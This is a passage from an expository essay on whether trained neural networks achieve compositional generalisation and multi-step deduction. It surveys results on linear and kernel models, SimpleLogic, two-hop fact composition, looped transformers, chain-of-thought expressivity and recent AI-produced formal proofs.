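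### Why training credits the whole along with the parts

The theory of linear networks helps explain such failures. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied deep linear networks (stacks of linear maps), whose training is simple enough to calculate exactly.

In one example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour. The input gives each of these features as 1 or −1 and also includes a one-hot vector that identifies the object. Part of the correct output depends only on the features, and the rest is a label unique to each object. A network must see all eight objects to learn all the labels. Any three objects with linearly independent feature vectors are enough to learn the part that depends on features, and four objects chosen at random include three such objects 91% of the time. A network that predicted this part from the features alone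 could therefore usually generalise after seeing half the objects.

An ordinary network mixes the two kinds of input. When a large object appears, its size and identity entries are both active, so gradient descent changes both weights. Suppose a network starts with very small weights and trains on all eight objects to output 1 for large ones and −1 for small ones. The size entry's weight ends up at 8/9 because all eight objects change it in the same direction. Each identity entry's weight ends up at 1/9 for a large object or −1/9 for a small one. The output for a large object seen in training is 8/9 + 1/9 = 1, but the output for a new large object without an identity entry is only 8/9.

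Jarvis and colleagues prove that ordinary networks mix the two in this way for every dataset in a family of this kind. Adding linear layers changes how the network learns but does not prevent the mixing. By the paper's strict standard, the network has failed to learn a systematic mapping. But a score of 8/9 is still clearly positive, so a threshold at 0 would give the right answer. The identity entry's share also shrinks as more objects share each feature, and is only 1/1025 with ten features and 1,024 objects.

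Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden layers removes some of the mixing, but the feature output depends on the features alone only if the inputs are separate too. Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network that had to read images of three handwritten digits and report both the individual digits and the whole number from 0 to 999. Learning the whole number interfered with learning the digits when the layers were shared, but a network with separate layers identified the digits well in new images. The researchers chose the division themselves, and how training could find the right one remains an open question.

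### A held-out pair of cards

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies kernel models, which compute fixed features of the input and train only a final linear map, called a readout. These models approximate some very wide networks. The features may be nonlinear, but the similarity of two inputs must depend only on how many components they share.

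Suppose a model is trained to add the values of two cards, left and right, each worth −1, 0 or 1. Training covers the five pairs that contain a 0 and leaves out (1, 1), whose total is 2. The features are one-hot entries for each left card, each right card and each pair, so (1, 0) activates three entries. All weights start at 0.

- The weight for "right card 0" stays at 0, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) push it equally hard in opposite directions.
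- The weights for "left card 1" and for the pair (1, 0) receive the same push at every step. Each ends at ½, which together gives the correct total of 1.
- The weight for "right card 1" ends at ½ for the same reason.
- The weight for the pair (1, 1) stays at 0, because its entry is never active in training.

For the held-out pair, the model therefore outputs ½ + ½ + 0 = 1 instead of 2. It fits every training example perfectly, but half of what it learned about each card is in the weight of a pair that does not help with new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. They prove that, for a whole family of such addition tasks, the model multiplies every held-out total by

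m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of card values that training combines with every other card, and S is the share of the features devoted to each single card. In the example, p = 1 and S = ⅓, so m = ½. Without entries for pairs, S would be ½ and m would be 1, so the totals would be exact. Training on more combinations also raises m, from ⅔ at p = 1 to 6/7 at p = 3 when S = 0.4.

### Tasks that a fixed set of features cannot extend

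For any held-out pair, a kernel model's output has the form f₁(left) + f₂(right), whatever the task. This form is enough to compute totals, apart from the shrinkage, and to infer order. A model that learns "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" can assign each person a height and subtract C's height from A's to determine whether A is taller than C.

It is not enough for equivalence. Suppose A, B and C belong to one family and D, E and F to another, and the model must say whether two people are in the same family. Training includes A with B, B with C, D with E, E with F, and B with E. The pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are held out, although their answers follow from the training facts. The model's outputs must satisfy

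out(A, C) + out(D, F) = out(A, F) + out(D, C)

because both sides equal f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F). The two outputs on the left should be positive and the two on the right negative, so at least one is wrong. The same equation showed that a linear map cannot compute "exclusive or" from separate truth values. Here the model can fit all the training pairs, and the problem appears only with new ones.

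In some tasks, the input has three components, a context and two features, and the context determines which feature decides the answer. A kernel model can generalize to new pairs of features if training includes each feature in each context, but it may learn a shortcut instead. In the hardest version of the task, the context alone predicts two thirds of the training answers, and models that relied on it got every held-out case wrong.

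Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar patterns in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on images. The networks produced totals that were too small for held-out pairs and did worse than chance on the hardest context task. But the proof applies only to fixed features. Completing group tables also requires more than adding a value for each element, and Huh's model could do it because it learned the matrices themselves.

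### How much variety is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested ordinary ReLU networks on tasks built from modules. Each module is a matrix, and a task takes a weighted sum of several modules and then applies ReLU. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out combinations. This held whether the networks received a list of the modules, a sentence naming them or just examples of the task. Given enough data, larger networks generalised better, even though they also had more capacity to memorise. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

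Scale helped only if the training combinations included every module and connected them, meaning that no group of modules appeared only with one another. Rarely seen modules also lowered the results. In the card game, suppose left cards A and B appear only with right cards C and D, and vice versa. We can then add 5 to the values of A and B and subtract 5 from those of C and D without changing any total in training. But this changes A's total with any other right card by 5, so the training data do not determine that total.

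Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They do not establish when gradient descent is guaranteed to find such a network. In the networks that generalised, a linear map applied to the hidden layers could identify the modules a task used. In image generators, too, success at combining concepts correlated with how well a linear map could identify the concepts.

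Studies of vision models reach compatible conclusions. Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that generalization to new combinations depended on the variety of combinations in the training data, not the amount of data. Greater variety led models to represent a combination as the sum of vectors for its separate concepts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model with a linear readout needs such a representation to generalize this way, with nearly perpendicular directions for different concepts. However, an additive part is not sufficient if training can also use entries for whole pairs, as the card example shows.

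Vocabulary size also matters. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a robot learner on a third of the possible combinations of verb, adjective and noun. The learner succeeded on 85.1% of the remaining combinations when the vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but on only 29% when it had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns.

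Moisio and colleagues measure variety in grammar by counting the different rules that can build a given type of phrase. For noun phrases, one rule builds "a cat" and "the mice", and another builds "a cat on a mat". COGS contains many words but few of these rules, which they think explains why its structural cases are hard. In altered versions of COGS and more than a hundred versions of SCAN, greater variety of rules was associated with better results on new structures, and greater variety of words with better results on new uses of words. The two associations were similarly strong.

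Direct examples of combination can also help a pretrained language model. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with between 0 and 250 examples of tasks that apply two operations in a row. The share of test tasks the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 0% to 33.6%. Success ranged from 69% of the tasks for one operation to none for others, such as cropping.

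### Structure built into the network

Another approach is to design the network to handle different parts separately. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did this with word order and word meaning and substantially improved results on SCAN. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), several methods are now nearly perfect on SCAN and COGS, but they require either artificially extended training data or major changes to the network that nobody has shown to work at scale.

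Tensor products keep items and roles separate, but Jarvis and colleagues point out that networks based on them must still learn consistent encodings for similar items, which the design does not guarantee. In Lake and Baroni's network trained on SCAN, the vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk", where 1 means the same direction, but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. Separate roles would not help much if a network does not encode "jump" as the same kind of item as "walk".

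### The wrong kind of system, or too little variety

Those who think the failures reveal the wrong kind of system can cite the specific errors the networks make. In a typical run of Lake and Baroni's "turn left" test, the network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Someone who had learned the rule for "and" would not make this mistake. Willkomm and colleagues' transformer failed on a function word that simply returns its argument, which a learner of general rules would have handled. These errors suggest that the networks matched patterns similar to those in their training data.

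The other reading is that the training data had too little variety. This easily explains why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump", and why a few dozen extra "jump" commands made such a difference. It also explains part of the decline that Willkomm and colleagues found on longer instructions, since 69.3% of the training questions had only two to four words. Redhardt and colleagues provide the best evidence for it, because their networks had no built-in modules and still handled held-out combinations almost perfectly.

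That result counts against a strong version of the first reading. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes one side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a prediction that networks will fail at tasks requiring new combinations, but ordinary networks sometimes succeed. The result does not count against the weaker claim that nothing in a network's design guarantees success.

The variety reading has a similar weakness if its supporters can blame any failure on missing data. It is testable only if they say beforehand which combinations are sufficient, as Redhardt and colleagues do for their modules.

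In some tests, whether the network made a mistake is unclear. If phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in the training data, the data fit both a general rule for noun phrases and a special rule for objects. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a test is unfair if the training data do not support the required generalisation. Moisio and colleagues consider this standard too strict. Kim and Linzen note that children probably don't hear such phrases in every position either, yet they learn the general rule. The disagreement is about whether a learner should prefer the general rule when the data fit both, and Moisio and colleagues' experiments suggest that more varied data can strengthen this preference.

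The first reading is correct for kernel models on equivalence. As long as the four family pairs in the example are held out, no amount of other training data can make a kernel model answer all four correctly. A network that learns its own features does not have this limit, but whether it finds suitable features depends on its training.

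## Whether trained networks carry out multi-step deduction

In a deduction, each conclusion can serve as a premise for the next, so a network has to apply rules repeatedly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied this with a set of artificial problems called SimpleLogic. They first constructed weights that let a network solve the problems, then tested whether training finds weights that work as well.

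### Weights that solve SimpleLogic

A SimpleLogic problem gives facts and rules about a person called Alice and asks whether another statement follows. Suppose Alice is tall and kind, and the rules are "if tall and kind, then brave" and "if brave, then famous". It follows in two steps that Alice is famous. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, with one to three conditions per rule. The longest deductions take six steps. The rules have no "not" and no variables, so the problems are small cases of Horn inference.

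The network is BERT, a transformer with 12 layers in the version used here. In the hand-written solution, the first layer turns the text into vectors and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. A round has two parts:

- Attention finds out which conditions hold. Each adjective has a vector of length 1, and the dot product of any two is below ½. The layer compares each condition with the conclusion of every rule and adds ¼ to the score if that conclusion is already established. A matching conclusion scores at least 1 and any other scores less than ¾, so after multiplication by a large constant nearly all the attention goes to the match. If several rules share a conclusion, an established one wins, which implements "or".
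- Two ReLU units compute "and". Attention returns a number between 0.8 and 1 for a true condition and between 0 and 0.2 for a false one. If s is the sum for three conditions, the units compute 10·ReLU(s − 2.3) − 10·ReLU(s − 2.4). Three true conditions give s ≥ 2.4 and an output of 1. A single false one gives s ≤ 2.2 and an output of 0.

The ReLU units form a steep ramp instead of a threshold, so this is a solution under reading (c). All the reasoning layers have the same weights. The 12-layer network solves every problem that takes at most ten steps, and a working version scored 100%.

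### What training finds instead

Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT on sets of 560,000 problems, generated in two ways. The "rule first" method draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "answer first" method decides at random which statements are true and then draws rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce every problem in SimpleLogic. A third test set came from a variant of "answer first" that gives statements more alternative proofs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for chains of different lengths; random guessing would score 50%.

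| Trained on | Tested on | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first | Rule first | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule first | Answer first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answer first | Answer first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answer first | Rule first | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Variant of answer first | 97.2 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

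Forward chaining gives the right answer regardless of how the problem was generated, so a network that had learned it would not show these drops. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to statistical shortcuts, such as using the number of rules to predict the answer. Adding a rule can add conclusions but never remove any, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are many rules. Among "rule first" problems, the answer was "true" for about half of those with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80.

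To test whether BERT used this shortcut, they selected problems so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. The network trained on ordinary "rule first" problems got 88.3% of the selected six-step problems right, down from 95.5% on ordinary ones. A network trained on the selected problems got 68.1% of six-step "answer first" problems right, compared with 57.3% for the network trained on ordinary problems.

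Removing every shortcut this way is impractical. If a problem has 15 facts, the answer is "true" 90.8% of the time. If it also has 58 rules of a certain average length, this rises to 99.1%. Balancing such cases would take at least 56 times as many problems. There is also no complete list of shortcuts to remove.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT did not learn to reason. This is hard to dispute for the network trained on "answer first" problems, which failed on a third of the one-step "rule first" problems. It is less clear for the network trained on "rule first" problems. That network's accuracy stayed above 99% for up to two steps and was 96% for three, which would also fit a network that carries out a few steps correctly and relies on statistics after that. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

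### Joining two learned facts

SimpleLogic supplies all the premises in the prompt. Language models also have to use facts from their training, and researchers usually test this with the shortest possible chain, which has two facts. For example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to give the birth year of Barack's wife without first writing "Michelle". Michelle, the object that links the two facts, is called the bridge.

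Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on an invented world of 2,000 objects with 20 facts each. All 40,000 facts were in the training data, but 5%, the solo facts, appeared only by themselves. The training data also contained joined facts made from the other 95%, such as the birth year of Barack's wife. There were 273,600 joined facts, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts that could form them.

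After about 14,000 training steps, the network fitted over 99% of the training data but got at most 9.2% of new joined facts right. Training for roughly 50 times as long raised the second figure to nearly 100%, another case of grokking. The network never learned to join two solo facts, even after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues changed hidden states, observed the effect on the answer, and found a two-stage mechanism. The lower layers look up the first fact to find the bridge, and the upper layers look up the second fact. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of "Michelle was born in 1964".

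This can explain both results. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 joined ones. The two-stage mechanism needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Training penalised large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. But a solo fact never serves as the second step of a training example, so copying it into the upper layers would not reduce the training loss.

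A second task supports this explanation. The network had to compare two people, for instance to say which is younger. After long training, it did this correctly even for people whose ages were solo facts. The lower layers look up both ages in parallel and the upper layers compare them, so the network needs only one copy of each fact.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) challenged the view that generalisation beyond the joined facts is impossible. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested solo facts separately in the first and second positions. The network eventually learned to answer when only the first fact was a solo fact, but it never did when the second was, as the storage explanation predicts.

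They also fitted a linear map from the middle layer to the last layer. The fit was almost perfect for single facts. The middle layer already contains the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output, much like the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues extracted from language models. The fit was clearly worse for two-step questions, which they attribute to a nonlinear step that combines the bridge with the second relation. However, the map received only the hidden state at the second relation, while the bridge was in the hidden state at the first, so missing information may explain part of the poor fit.

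Even a network with the two-stage mechanism may not reason well about new material. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that this mechanism can form without grokking and that grokked networks do not always use it. Networks with the mechanism learned new facts faster in some set-ups, but the mechanism transferred to new domains only to a limited extent.

### Running the same layers twice

If missing copies are the problem, a network that passes its input through the same layers twice should avoid it, because both steps can then use one copy of each fact. The hand-written SimpleLogic solution already had this form. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained such looped transformers on a dataset the same size as Wang and colleagues'. With one pass through four layers, the network never learned to join solo facts. With two passes, it learned to do so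 after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes, after 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, failed to learn this.

When Kohli and colleagues ran more passes at test time, the looped networks could also follow longer chains than those in training, although too many passes made the answers worse. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looping raised accuracy on pairs of solo facts to 84% for one network design and 54% for another. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, the two designs reached 66% and 62%.

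Sharing the layers is not always enough for a network to answer two-step questions. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used two separate worlds with the same relations and gave joined facts for only one of them. That world had two joined facts for each single fact, a far lower ratio than in the earlier experiments. A plain looped transformer correctly answered at most 1.2% of the two-step questions about the other world.

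As a remedy, Zhang and Chen average the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns them after the first pass, and make the result available to the second pass. If the network is nearly certain of Michelle, the result is almost the embedding of "Michelle". With this change and training on the answers alone, two of the three versions reached 98% to 100% on the other world.

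When Zhang and Chen passed on the hidden state instead, final accuracy was 3% or less. Yet during training on the answers alone, this hidden state predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. This is good evidence that the second step needs the bridge in the form in which objects enter ordinary single-fact sentences.

The result was weaker when the networks learned to predict every token, as language models do, instead of just the answers. The version that coped best with this training reached an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49%. It still recalled the single facts perfectly and usually found the bridge, but it increasingly failed at the second step. The decline persisted when Zhang and Chen replaced the targets with idealised probabilities that treated all objects alike. It disappeared when they also dropped the targets for every word except the answer in the two-step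 sentences. Nobody knows how these targets damage the second step. The experiments used tiny networks and a single sentence pattern.

Models trained at a larger scale also do poorly on two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of text, on questions about birth years. All the models scored at least 99.1% on questions that needed one step. When questions needed two steps, most models were close to guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest transformers' advantage.

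### What written steps add

A model can avoid these difficulties by writing the bridge down. Once it has written "Barack's wife is Michelle", it needs only one more fact, when Michelle was born, which the lower layers can look up in the usual way. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do more sequential computation. The number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence for a single token. If it writes more tokens before the answer, it runs through all the layers for each one, and each run can use the tokens already written.

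They also replace an uncertain intermediate result with a definite one. The model computes a probability for each possible token and picks one, and the next run starts from that token's embedding. Suppose three names have probabilities 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. Picking the most likely name turns these into 1, 0 and 0, much as the threshold turned the 2 for Ann and Dan into 1. Small errors therefore do not build up. In a chain of linear maps, they can. If each map passed only 0.9 of the weight to the right name, and none of the lost weight returned, less than half the weight would be on the right name after seven steps.

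Picking a single name removes small errors but makes large ones worse. If the right name has probability 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, picking the likelier name discards the right one, and the next step uses a false premise at full strength. Models often sample tokens according to their probabilities, so they sometimes pick even an unlikely wrong name. A model can recover only if it later detects the mistake in its output.

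Theorists have worked out how much the additional steps help. For an input of length n, idealised transformers have these limits and abilities:

| Number of written steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can, if their gates can count |
| Proportional to log n | At most what a computer can with memory proportional to log n |
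| Proportional to n | Every task of tracking a system with finitely many states, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

The first and last rows follow the overview in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The second and third are results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result in the fourth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that the third row includes the word problem of S₅, which transformers without written steps probably cannot solve for all input lengths.

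The fourth row includes Horn inference without variables, which is P-complete. The model can do this by forward chaining, writing down each new conclusion. A SimpleLogic problem has at most 30 statements, so it needs at most 30 written conclusions. Each conclusion takes one round of inference, so longer chains need more writing but no more layers. Even with unlimited steps, a model cannot decide validity in full predicate logic.

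Loops are another way to add sequential steps. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can reproduce any deterministic computation done with written steps in the same number of iterations, and can do strictly more than written steps when the number of iterations is only logarithmic. Loops and written steps can also work together. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model that takes two reasoning steps for each written step could reason twice as deep with the same amount of writing.

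All these results are about whether a suitable transformer exists. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* warns that they do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use the steps well. Written steps in the training data can help a transformer learn, just as intermediate results turned a large parity problem into a series of small ones, but someone or something has to supply useful steps.

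### From "Faith and Fate" to machine-checked proofs

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) is an influential paper on the limits of transformers in multi-step tasks. Wang and colleagues summarise it as finding that transformers seem to reduce such reasoning to "linearized pattern matching". Their own proposed explanation is that the upper layers lack the necessary facts.

In their 2024 tests, commercial models had to work out from thousands of indirect comparisons which of two people was younger, or whether they were the same age. The best score, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, was 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Asking this model to write out its reasoning lowered its score, mainly because it often concluded that the answer was impossible to determine. A small transformer trained on the same facts until it grokked scored 99.3%.

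Those results come from models that are now more than two years old. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the difficulty of approximation (Aaronson 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*). Some of the results, including this proof, are also written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step.

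In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, described in Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. For a matrix with the rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums over all the ways to choose one entry from each row and column, which is already 3,628,800 terms for a 10 × 10 matrix. The determinant has a shortcut whose length is polynomial in n, the number of rows. The new theorem establishes that the permanent has none. Anthropic's version, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, proves that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

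2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial.

The theorem also bears on reading (b). The permanent is multilinear in the matrix's rows, so a function can be multilinear even if no reasonably small arrangement of additions and multiplications computes it.

As evidence about deduction, the length of the proof is just as important. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, which has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Systems built on networks that learn by gradient descent can thus produce valid deductions thousands of times longer than a SimpleLogic chain. They can do so on questions that had been open for decades, which contradicts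 the claim that they only match patterns in problems people have already solved.

Much of this success is due to the checker. If a model gets each line right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of writing 73,000 correct lines is only about one in 1,500. But if a checker identifies the faulty lines, the model can rewrite them until every line passes. We therefore can't tell from the finished proof how reliable the model is without such checks. Models are still unreliable on long inputs in other tests. In StateBench, the commercial models fell to chance on the harder kinds of long update sequence.

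The checker is a conventional program that applies exact rules to symbols. It guarantees that a finished proof is valid, but it did not generate the argument. Checking random strings of symbols would not produce a proof of this length in any realistic time, so the trained model must be very good at proposing steps that advance the proof.

None of this shows that linear maps alone can carry out deduction. These models have nonlinear functions in their layers, and choosing each output token is also a nonlinear step. Without the nonlinear functions, one pass through a fixed number of layers would compute only a polynomial of fixed degree, even if attention kept its multiplications. The proofs also don't show how the model represents the rules it uses. It may have learned something like relation matrices for some of them, but other internal mechanisms could produce a correct Lean file just as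 well.
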